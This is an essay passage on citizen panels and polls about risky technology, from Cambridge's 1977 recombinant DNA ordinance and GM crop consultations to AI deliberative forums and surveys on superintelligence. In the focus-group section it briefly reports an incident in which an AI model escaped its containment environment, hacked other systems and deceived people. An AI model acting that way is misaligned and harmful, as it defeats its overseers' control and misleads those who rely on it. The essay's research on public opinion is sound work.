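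On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 experiments and for a board to examine the matter, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the members himself. According to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, he told reporters that a panel of supporters and opponents would become a "debating society" and that scientists who knew the subject already had opinions about it. His nine choices included a public health nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor and an environmental policy researcher. Later accounts give the number of members as seven or eight. Because Sullivan chose the members instead of drawing them by lottery, the board was not a mini-public, and nobody can say how well it represented the city. Two of the nine had sat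 on the city council, which would have been unlikely in a random draw.

The panel's members met twice a week for about four months and heard advocates from both sides, as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation, together more than twice the time the Edmonton panel spent on energy policy.

The board found unanimously that the research could go ahead in P3 laboratories. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who supported the research, and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed it, both praised the board's work. But one member compared the process to a trial in which jurors agree by wearing one another out, which makes the unanimity less impressive.

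In February 1977 the council turned most of the recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The main terms of the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) were:

- Every laboratory in the city had to follow the NIH guidelines, which elsewhere applied only to research with NIH money.
- P3 experiments had to use *E. coli* of at least the "EK2" grade, a weakened form that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
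- Laboratories had to train their staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether any were living in workers' guts.
- Each institution's safety committee needed a community member with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.
- Experiments that needed more protection than P3 with EK2 were illegal.

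The ordinance contains no probabilities. The NIH had already sorted experiments by hazard, so the board could leave risk estimates to scientists and decide which safeguards it wanted at each level and the highest level it would allow. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board, explained that members expected the NIH to move some experiments from P4 laboratories down to P3, so they added the EK2 rule as insurance "at not much trouble to the researcher". Meselson's only reservation was that the rule was stricter than P3 work required.

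### How the settlement lasted

The NIH later relaxed its guidelines so far that Harvard no longer needed the laboratory, which became offices. Cambridge kept its system. In 1981 the council voted eight to one for new rules aimed at private companies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, requires annual permits, keeps the community members and still bans work at the highest containment level. Cambridge Day (2026) reported that in June 2026, fifty years after the hearings, the city committee still existed and 130 biotechnology companies held permits.

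Vellucci's opinion was much less stable. He called for a two-year ban in 1976 and voted for the ordinance in 1977. In 1981 he cast the only vote against the new rules, because he thought DNA work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people. He later cut the ribbon at the first Cambridge laboratory of Biogen, a biotechnology company, and said he liked such experiments "particularly when they pay taxes".

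The ordinance could outlast such changes of mind partly because its rules could change without a new political fight, loosening as tests on weakened strains gave reassuring results. The 1977 text followed the NIH guidelines as amended, but the city committee had to approve any experiment that the NIH moved to a lower level. By 1993 this check was weaker, and an NIH amendment took effect in Cambridge unless the city's health commissioner acted within 60 days.

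Companies also came to like the arrangement. In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue that the city's biosafety ordinance, then the most restrictive in the United States, created a friendly environment for business and helped keep the industry in the city. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who had testified against the research, similarly says that companies didn't mind rules as long as they knew what the rules were. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), residents feel protected by the process, while fear drives the debate in some surrounding towns. The department is not a neutral judge, however, because it helps run the process.

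Fifty years without a disaster in one city is weak evidence that the board was right about the danger. It rules out, at 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 6% (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), and nobody at the hearings had suggested a risk that high. The absence of a known public health crisis from this research anywhere in the world is much better evidence, but that evidence wasn't available in 1976. The board may have judged well or been lucky that later experiments supported its judgment.

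The geneticist George Church, who was a young researcher at Harvard at the time, says the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored the possibility that someone would deliberately use the technique to cause harm. The board apparently did not consider that possibility in a hundred hours of testimony and discussion.

### Food and farming

Denmark gave lay panels a regular role in such disputes. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. At a consensus conference, a lay panel prepares over two weekends and then questions experts in public for several days. Parliament afterwards excluded genetically modified animals from a national research programme.

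Panels in Denmark, Canada and Australia considered genetically modified food in March 1999, so comparing them is a rough test of whether panels agree. All three asked for labelling and for stricter or more open regulation. The Australian panel also wanted no new commercial releases until better rules were in place. The panels had different briefings and witnesses, so the similarity proves little, but they seem to have agreed more closely on what rules were needed than on whether new releases should wait for them.

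Britain's government sponsored a much larger exercise, "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003. Anyone could attend its open meetings or fill in a feedback form, so campaigners could easily dominate both. According to the Open University, the organisers also recruited ten discussion groups to counter this. They excluded people who already knew a lot about the dispute or had taken part in it, and brought each group together at the beginning and at the end.

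GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic modification, reports in *Most Britons oppose GM crops* that 54% of the people who returned forms never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. The recruited groups instead wanted further trials, firm regulation, demonstrated benefits to society and trusted answers about health and the environment before the crops went ahead, according to the organisers' findings in FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003). A MORI survey commissioned by the exercise's evaluators, described in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), produced results that differed from both groups' answers.

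| Who answered | How they came to take part | View of GM crops or food |
|---|---|---|
| 36,557 people who returned forms | They chose to | 54% never; 2% in any circumstances |
| Ten discussion groups | Recruited, without people active in the dispute | Caution, with conditions |
| 1,363 people in the MORI survey | Quota sample of the population | 36% opposed; 13% in favour; about 40% neither |

Treating the forms as public opinion would have overstated how settled the public was. But the survey also gave the government little support for going ahead. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 85% thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. Many of the same people expected benefits, and 56% thought the crops could help people in developing countries.

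The forms also show how much a yes-or-no question can leave out. Besides the 54% who said never, 18% would accept GM crops if there was no risk of cross-contamination, and 13% wanted more research before any decision. If these two groups had been made to answer yes or no, support could have been anywhere from 2% to 33%, depending on the question's wording, even before counting the people who gave some other answer.

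In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one GM maize, subject to restrictions. Bayer, the company behind it, withdrew the crop within weeks and complained that the restrictions made it uneconomic. Expensive conditions can easily turn an approval into a refusal in practice. The Cambridge board's conditions cost researchers little.

### Does learning more change people's minds?

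The more participants in "GM Nation?" engaged with the subject of GM, the harder their attitudes became, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). This appeared to contradict the hope that information reassures people. But people who were already worried had more reason to read about GM crops, so their worry may have come first.

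An experiment can separate the two. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and Fife-Schaw (2010), in *Public attitudes to genomic science*, randomly assigned people who had taken part in a 2003 national survey to watch a short, neutral film on genetics, a version that also covered regulation, or no film. Each person then answered 51 questions on subjects such as GM food, genetic testing and therapeutic cloning. The UK Data Service holds answers from 867 people, 458 of whom answered again by telephone three months later.

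Sturgis and colleagues found little evidence that the information had changed attitudes. Hall and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, reporting no change compared with the controls, either immediately or months later. If a film can't change attitudes in either direction, the hardening of attitudes in "GM Nation?" probably had more to do with who took part, or with arguing in public, than with facts.

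One reason for caution is that the film made less educated people more likely to drop out of the study, and they may have been the people it would have affected most. Another is that watching a film provides much less information than four months of cross-examining scientists. The result fits Yankelovich's view that information plays a minor part in forming a judgment, but it can't show how deliberation would have affected the same people.

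### The Swiss moratorium

Swiss voters have given two apparently opposite verdicts on genetic engineering. In June 1998, 66.7% rejected an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified animals and plants. In November 2005, 55.7% accepted a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops and raising modified animals for food.

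Voters may not have changed their minds between the two votes. The first proposal would also have restricted medical research and had no time limit, while the second covered only farming and would expire. Someone who valued new medicines but saw little need for modified maize could consistently have voted no on the first and yes on the second. Swiss voters made a similar choice about nuclear power in 1990.

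The government had opposed the moratorium, warning in the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2004) that uncertainty could drive researchers abroad. By 2009 it was proposing an extension itself, to allow time for more scientific work, as the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) explains. Parliament has extended the moratorium five times, most recently in June 2025. It now runs until the end of 2030, for a total of 25 years rather than the five that voters approved.

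The Swiss ban covers only commercial growing. Field trials and the sale of GM food and animal feed remain legal with permission, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Switzerland has never authorised a genetically modified plant, the Swiss Academy of Sciences notes, so no farmer has to give up a crop. Each extension therefore requires little sacrifice, as did leaving the Zwentendorf nuclear plant switched off in Austria.

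Politicians still support the moratorium by large margins. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the lower house approved the latest extension by 153 votes to 42. Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering* reports that Albert Rösti, the environment minister, said conventional genetic modification had not delivered what its supporters promised and warned that "we only lose trust once on these issues". Voters have not voted on the moratorium since 2005, so its survival is better evidence of parliament's views than of theirs.

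The next test for the moratorium that Swiss voters approved in 2005 is what counts as genetic engineering. Breeders can now use gene editing to make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, and researchers developed the best-known tool, CRISPR, only after the vote. The moratorium covers such plants, but the government has drafted a separate law for them, which the business federation economiesuisse considers too restrictive (*Neue Züchtungsverfahren*, 2026). The European Parliament adopted looser rules for some edited plants on 17 June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), and England passed a law to do so in 2023.

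Opponents tried to bring the matter back to Swiss voters. Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* (2026) reports that their initiative failed in June 2026 and that they filed a complaint claiming thousands of signatures had gone missing. Parliament could keep the moratorium but exempt edited plants, which would allow crops that many people who voted for the moratorium would have wanted to stop. Other supporters may have objected only to mixing genes from different species and would accept the exemption. The 2005 ballot doesn't show which group was larger.

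### Editing human embryos

Two recent citizens' juries considered genetic changes that parents could pass on to their children. Both followed the news in 2018 that a Chinese scientist had edited the genomes of twin girls before birth. In June 2021, 23 Australians met for four days in Canberra to consider under what circumstances, if any, genome editing would be acceptable. They were open to medical uses under strict oversight. A British jury met near Cambridge, England, in September 2022 to discuss whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Most of its members said yes, with conditions on safety, regulation and fair access.

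The juries broadly agreed, but the British result is hard to generalise because all 21 jury members had a genetic condition themselves or in their families. Organisers had good reason to recruit them, since they knew what such conditions are like and stood to gain or lose most. People who don't expect to use a treatment might weigh its risks to later generations differently. The members also agreed only that the government should consider a change, which falls well short of permission to edit an embryo.

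In the journal *Science* in 2020, John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, with at least 100 members from around the world, because an inherited change can spread across borders. The assembly does not appear to have met.

### Is a conditional judgment more stable?

Panels asked about genetic engineering tend to set terms for its use. Some terms concern probability, such as a demand for more trials, but many would still matter if everyone agreed on the size of the risk. The British groups wanted benefits for society and not just for producers, and the embryo jury considered only serious medical conditions. Many participants in "GM Nation?" also suspected that the government had already decided and would ignore them, a concern that safety data could not resolve. Clem had made the same kind of objection in Cambridge when he asked who had written the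 guidelines.

Attaching a condition to a judgment can make it more stable, because the verdict can change with the evidence while the standard stays the same. Under the Cambridge ordinance, a forbidden experiment could become permitted once scientists had shown it to be less dangerous, and nobody had to abandon their original position. If people have given a plain yes or no, new evidence forces them to defend or reverse it.

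But some conditions last only because they are vague. Nearly everyone can agree to GM crops "if they are safe", and will keep agreeing as long as nobody defines "safe". The British groups set roughly four requirements: trials, regulation, social benefit and trusted answers. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Readers could therefore be right to interpret the groups' answer as either "yes, with conditions" or "probably not".

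In Cambridge, the conditions were specific and the city set up a committee to check them. "GM Nation?" produced no equivalent. Its participants could say that they wanted trusted answers, but they had no way to decide later whether they had received any. Whoever judges whether a condition has been met holds much of the power that the panel seemed to have, which is a particular problem when the panel already distrusted the government.

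These cases can't establish that attaching conditions makes a judgment more stable. Cambridge might have kept an unconditional permission just as long, because the research turned out well and brought in taxes. The South Australian nuclear jury could have set conditions but refused outright. A fair test would ask some randomly chosen groups for a yes or no and others for their conditions, then give everyone the same new evidence months later. The groups that set conditions should agree before seeing that evidence on what would satisfy them. Otherwise they could reinterpret the conditions to fit their new views, and a change of mind would look like consistency.

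Conditions are also less useful when a mistake is permanent. Cambridge could revoke a permit or close a laboratory, but neither would stop a bacterium that was already spreading. This is the fear about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Most of the debate since then has been among specialists. No lay panel comparable to the Cambridge board appears to have considered mirror life, or research that makes pathogens more dangerous, in 2025 or 2026.

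A panel that did so could still set conditions, but someone would have to verify that they were met before anyone made the organism. The nearest model in the Cambridge ordinance is its last rule, which banned experiments above a certain level of hazard. The board accepted research it thought the city could contain, and the council outlawed the rest without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

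## What deliberating publics have said about AI

Many more lay panels have discussed AI than mirror life, but they have barely discussed whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Since 2023, companies, universities and governments have asked randomly selected people about chatbots, smart glasses, decision-making software and the future of jobs. Participants made only a few remarks about losing control of AI, which was not on the organisers' agendas.

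| Deliberation | People taking part | Subject | Catastrophic risk on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, England, November 2023 | 12 | The UK's AI Safety Summit and the events around it | No, but members raised it |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should behave | No |
| Meta's forum on AI agents, October 2024 | About 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Personalised agents | No |
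| Poll on Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | 202 from across the US and 52 from Colorado | Software that makes decisions about people | No |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | What AI agents should do, and under what controls | No |
| Meta's forum on AI glasses, November 2025 | 319 in the US | When the glasses may record, and who decides | No |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | Chosen by the members | No, but the preamble touches on it |
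| South Korean deliberation, autumn 2026 | 200 | Income, jobs, redistribution and access to AI | No |

### Who chose the questions

Meta sponsored several of the largest events, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran them as deliberative polls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum, where participants rated 38 proposals on questions such as whether a chatbot should imitate a human, remember past conversations or serve as a romantic partner. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), the 2024 forum moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

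Five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined Meta for the industry-wide forum. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants supported using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of high-risk ones, but became more open to high-risk tasks if the user had to approve the final step. "High-risk" meant a medical or financial task that could go badly for one person. As with genetic engineering, people attached conditions to their approval, but nobody asked them what conditions they would set for uses that could endanger everyone.

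It makes sense for companies to ask about products they are about to release, and people can answer these questions partly from experience. But a company has little reason to pay for a panel on whether it should stop building more powerful systems.

The Colorado poll was about a public law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, in areas such as work, housing and health care, but does not cover generative AI. The organisers compared the participants with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Only 52 Coloradans deliberated, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 points between the state and national panels, and the poll could reveal only large differences between them.

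South Korea's government chose its own agenda too. Financial News' *How Will AI Change Jobs, Income and Welfare?* (2026) reported in September that 200 citizens would discuss what a "basic society" should look like in the age of AI. The plan in 정 (2026), *AI·상생·일자리…올해 '숙의공론화' 안건으로 선정*, covers income security, future work, how to pay for and share the gains, and universal access to AI. It allowed two months for the discussions, with proposals due in early November and final recommendations by the end of the year. South Korea had earlier asked 471 citizens to consider two reactors, but this plan asks citizens to consider AI as a matter of welfare policy.

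The smallest panel came closest to the subject of catastrophe. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes 12 randomly selected members of the public who followed the AI Safety Summit and the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around it. After four days they made seven recommendations, none of which mentions a catastrophe. The recommendations include a global governing body for AI and something like an aircraft's flight recorder for AI models.

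But members also listed what they had wanted to hear more about, including "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction" (Davies 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). It isn't surprising that the subject came up, since they had just spent a week surrounded by talk of AI safety. Still, without being prompted, they saw it as a practical problem that the experts had neglected.

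### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss assembly is a better test of what people choose to discuss, because its members picked the issues themselves. EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend. Those 177 were 2.5% of the people invited, below the 4% that is typical in the OECD's data. The organisers then drew 40 members, balancing them by age, sex, education and politics but not by attitude to AI, although the questionnaire had asked about it.

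Before the assembly, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. This concern ranked fourth of six, behind criminal misuse (81%), fake content (77%) and privacy (65%). In a question about policy priorities, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of the answers, or about 40% of respondents, since each could choose two.

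The members met for four days over two weekends and wrote 20 proposals on five issues: the state's role, education and access, work, labelling human and AI creations, and responsible use. Loss of control was not one of the issues. The members wanted a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime.

The expert sessions may partly explain this. EPFL's list of the topics they covered includes how AI works, the resources it needs, data security, regulation and Switzerland's digital independence, but not loss of control. The members also had to address their proposals to Swiss society and politicians, who have little influence over the American and Chinese companies that build the most capable systems. A member could worry about uncontrollable AI and still prefer to spend the four days on something Switzerland can do.

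The worry did resurface in the preamble, which the organisers wrote from members' closing remarks. It uses the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" and calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. No proposal explains how to set or enforce those limits.

The hosts may have influenced the members in other ways. An EPFL professor addressed them on both days of the first weekend, and one of their proposals was lasting research funding for institutions such as EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey, so they might have made the same request anywhere. A second assembly held elsewhere with different speakers would help show whether the hosts influenced the request.

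### How opinions changed

Meta's 2023 forum offers the best evidence of how deliberating about AI changes opinions, because it had a control group of 1,108 people. For each country, Chang and colleagues subtract the control group's average change from the participants' average change, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the 36 comparisons they report per country, 11 were statistically significant in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. At the usual 5% threshold, about two per country would be significant by chance, so the forum had little detectable effect on average American opinion.

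Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that did not shift are also considered judgments, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That may be true of some participants, but a steady average can't show that individuals kept their opinions. In this forum, participants' positions relative to one another changed a great deal, as did those of the control group.

The forum held separate deliberations on the same proposals in four countries, so it also provides a rough test of whether panels agree. In all four countries, deliberation lowered support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, by between 0.5 and 1.1 points relative to the controls. It raised support for using them if people knew and could delete their history. On other proposals, the countries moved in opposite directions. Support for secretly using a chatbot to help with one's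 relationships fell by 0.7 points in Brazil and rose by 0.5 in Germany. Brazilians started out more favourable (4.4 against 3.2 in Germany), so these shifts would have brought the two countries closer.

The forum on AI glasses shows how much an apparently firm majority can depend on the wording. After deliberating, 68% of participants agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, "based on social norms and expectations", but 65% opposed having no rules for such use (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). At least 32% must have held both views, compared with at least 7% beforehand. These participants may have regarded social norms as a kind of rule. Even so, opponents of regulation could cite the first figure and supporters the second.

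The same participants answered some questions twice, about the present and about a world ten years from now in which AI glasses are common. After deliberation, 86% wanted users to control what the glasses capture when asked about the present, and 83% when asked about the imagined future. People can evidently give consistent answers about a hypothetical technology when it closely resembles one they know, but an AI system that nobody can switch off would be much harder to imagine.

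Participants also tended to become more favourable to AI. Meta's three forums on AI recruited ten national samples between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Swiss members also reported a more favourable view. These before-and-after figures are not adjusted for controls, and part of the change may come from trying AI products. During the 2023 forum, for example, the share of American participants who had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT rose from 60% to 71%.

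The audience at the Harvard talk on extinction moved towards concern instead. Perhaps the direction depends on whether people spend a weekend on AI's uses or an hour on its dangers. If so, we can't use the favourable shifts in Meta's forums to predict how a panel on catastrophic risk would move, and whoever sets the agenda has considerable influence over the verdict.

No organiser appears to have published a follow-up survey of any of these panels months later. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) reports that two members of the People's Panel later spoke at an industry conference, but nobody seems to have checked whether members still held the views they had expressed.

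### No panel on superintelligence

As of early December 2026, no mini-public appears to have focused mainly on superintelligence or an AI catastrophe, though a small local one could have gone unnoticed. The Stanford lab's list, *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, includes events on chatbots, agents and the reliability of information, but none on catastrophic risk.

The nearest equivalent is an "AI Risk Inquiry" by Project Save the World, a discussion group. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes five weekly sessions from late October 2025, with reading between sessions. The participants were members who had signed up, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. They adopted recommendations by consensus. The first, in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), is about the energy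 and water that data centres use.

A one-day event in Edinburgh in spring 2026 brought together 99 people as stakeholders, not as a random sample. The event's report recommends a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

### What ordinary polls have asked

The only figures on what the wider public thinks of superintelligence come from polls that asked about it directly. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults, two results of which accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. 64% wanted developers either to hold back superhuman AI until there was proof that people could control it safely, or never to build it, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute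 campaigns for strict limits on such systems.

The two figures leave out the 31% of respondents who gave other answers. The 64% also combines people who would accept superhuman AI on certain conditions with people who never would. The institute reports these groups separately for the less powerful "expert-level" AI, with 40% wanting a halt until it was proven safe and 17% wanting it never built. If opinion on superhuman AI divides similarly, most of the 64% would have to reconsider once it was proven safe.

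A second survey shows how much people's answers depend on the alternatives they are offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. Its title suggests that the institute hoped to find a majority in favor of AI safety. Respondents came from online panels that anyone can join, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. The table compares several ways of asking whether to hold back more powerful AI until it is safe.

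| Survey | What people could choose | Support for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Agree or disagree: no AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% |
| Future of Life Institute | Several approaches to superhuman AI | 64%, including "never" |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% |
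| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Some of this variation comes from differences in content. A ban on everything more powerful than today's AI would cover many systems that are not smarter than humans. Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which probably inflates the 82%.

The fall from 63% to 21% is different, because the ban was the same in both questions. Voters' answers could still be consistent. Someone who likes mandatory standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. At least 42% of respondents backed the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. The standards included preventing AI from escaping human control, so voters who chose them over a ban had not necessarily dismissed the danger.

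A question about local data centres had a similar result. Support for keeping them out was 57% when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules and 38% when the alternative was one with AI rules. The ranking of the options may be quite stable, but a campaigner can quote either figure as the public's view of a ban.

Surveys on broader questions find a more divided public. The Future of Life Institute cites a Quinnipiac University poll from April 2025 in which 44% expected AI to do more harm than good and 38% expected the opposite. A month earlier, YouGov found 37% of Americans concerned that AI could end the human race. These figures are consistent with the majorities that favor caution, since someone who expects AI to be beneficial can still want proof that it is safe.

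It is less clear what people mean by such answers. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted for *The Argument*, an American magazine, in May and June 2026. Of those surveyed, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

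Some respondents may have ticked "likely" to express unease. People who expected everyone to die would probably not rank other problems higher, unless they thought the danger was distant or that nothing could be done about it. In the earlier survey, the typical estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is another reason not to take such answers literally.

### How an incident made catastrophe plausible

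Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest what can turn unease into a belief that the danger is real. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held two rounds of "dial tests" with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how much they liked each part. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what changed between the rounds.

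In July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, details had emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the isolated environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, and the groups no longer thought talk of catastrophe sounded like scaremongering. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

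This was not a controlled experiment. Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for regulation, and it also changed other parts of the script, including adding an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. The second round also prompted participants to talk about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so vivid images may explain some of the effect. But an AI system escaping containment is also evidence that such escapes can happen. As with Fukushima, it is hard to tell whether people changed their minds for good reasons or because they were frightened. Engagious did not ask them to estimate probabilities, which might have helped.

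Support for specific policies seemed to depend much less on fear. In the first round, participants supported six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The measures in the final script included government testing, a "kill switch" and mandatory reporting of incidents. Karger had suggested that people who disagree about the size of the risk might still agree on precautions, and these results are consistent with that. However, the evidence is a summary by the firm that wrote the scripts, and it is easy to support a measure when nobody has to pay for it.

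### How settled opinion is

To judge whether opinion on AI is settled, one would want the same question put to comparable samples year after year. For superintelligence, the surveys described here use different wordings, so the gap between 64% in 2025 and 82% in 2026 can't show a trend. Meta's forums did repeat a broader question in the United States:

| Share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
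|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| November 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The starting figure fell by 11.6 points in the two years between the forums, more than it rose during either deliberation. The forums sampled different people, and chance could account for a gap of about 7 points between them, so this fall is probably real. The figure after deliberation fell by 7.2 points (9.7 in the lab's report), which is too close to that margin to be sure the change is real. Deliberation may have partly offset the growing pessimism, but it didn't prevent whatever happened between the forums from affecting people's judgments.

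Age differences are another reason to expect opinion to change. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. Half of the younger group preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. If younger voters keep these views, support for strict rules will weaken as they replace older voters. This seems to have happened with opposition to nuclear power in Italy. Support may not weaken if people become more cautious with age.

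Public support for some kind of AI safeguard seems more stable than Jerusalem Demsas, editor of *The Argument*, suggested when she said of public opinion on AI that "nothing is stable or stagnant". Across eight versions of the question in the institute's survey, between 59% and 78% of voters favoured more federal oversight, and Democrats and Republicans differed little on most measures. But all eight come from one survey over two days, so they are better evidence that support holds across different wordings than that it lasts over time.

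They also do not show whether this support would survive sustained argument. The institute paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, which is more than many pollsters do, but respondents had only a moment to consider it. Support for Clinton's health plan also looked solid until interviewers pressed people about its costs. In Engagious' groups, some liberals already doubted that the government could enforce the rules competently, and some conservative men feared that China would ignore them. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement, but none of the panels has yet had to decide what to do if China refuses to sign one.

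## Whether a panel's judgment can count as public consent

Even if a panel considered an AI catastrophe and reached a verdict that was stable in all five senses, people who were not on the panel could still ask why the verdict should bind them. The argument for letting deliberating citizens decide rests on the assumption that they speak for the wider public. Whether they can depends partly on what kind of acceptance a government needs.

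### Four kinds of acceptance

"Public consent" can refer to any of these:

- Consent is permission that people give for themselves, knowing the risk and free to refuse. A volunteer who signs the form for a vaccine trial has consented.
- Endorsement is the judgment that a decision is right. A resident who has studied the plans for a reactor and wants it built endorses it, even if nobody asked her permission.
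- Acquiescence is going along with a decision one disagrees with. Nearly all the South Korean panel members who wanted to stop the two reactors said they would respect the vote to finish them.
- Trust is leaving the judgment to someone else, as airline passengers do with mechanics whose work they never see.

Acquiescence is easy to mistake for the other three, because a government that meets no protest can't tell whether people agree, have given up or have never heard of the plan. In a symposium introduced by Jane Mansbridge, the political theorist Daniela Cammack argues that we can infer that people who took no part were comfortable with others deciding only if everyone who wished to take part could have. A referendum roughly passes this test, but a panel chosen by lot fails it because only those selected can take part. Even with a referendum, the inference can be wrong. In Taiwan in 2025,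 opponents of restarting a reactor could defeat the proposal by staying at home.

### Fishkin's argument and Lafont's objection

James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, argues that a good random sample starts with the public's mix of opinions, so its final opinions show what an informed public would think. A government has to act on some version of public opinion, and Fishkin thinks it should prefer the informed one. His example is a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan about replacing the state pension with individual investment accounts. Support fell from 69% to 29% once participants understood that they would bear the investment risk themselves.

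The philosopher Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, accepts for the sake of argument that the sample initially resembles the public, but objects that deliberation then destroys the resemblance. At the end of the Japanese poll, 29% of participants favoured the accounts, while presumably about 69% of everyone else still did. There would have been little point in bringing participants together if they had not changed their minds. But because they did, Lafont argues, their voice is no longer that of the actual people.

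People who were not on the panel cannot assume that they would have changed their minds too, since the members who ended up in the minority heard the same evidence. The South Korean panel's undecided members, for example, split 81 to 73 in favour of finishing the reactors. If an undecided person outside the panel knew only that it had voted to go ahead, and assumed that she would have agreed, she would have had about a 53% chance of being right.

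A defender of panels could drop the claim that they resemble the public and argue only that informed people make better decisions. Lafont replies that this is an argument for whichever group decides best, which might be experts, or a group that includes foreigners and leaves out anyone with a bias. The argument also makes it hard to explain why uninformed people should vote in elections.

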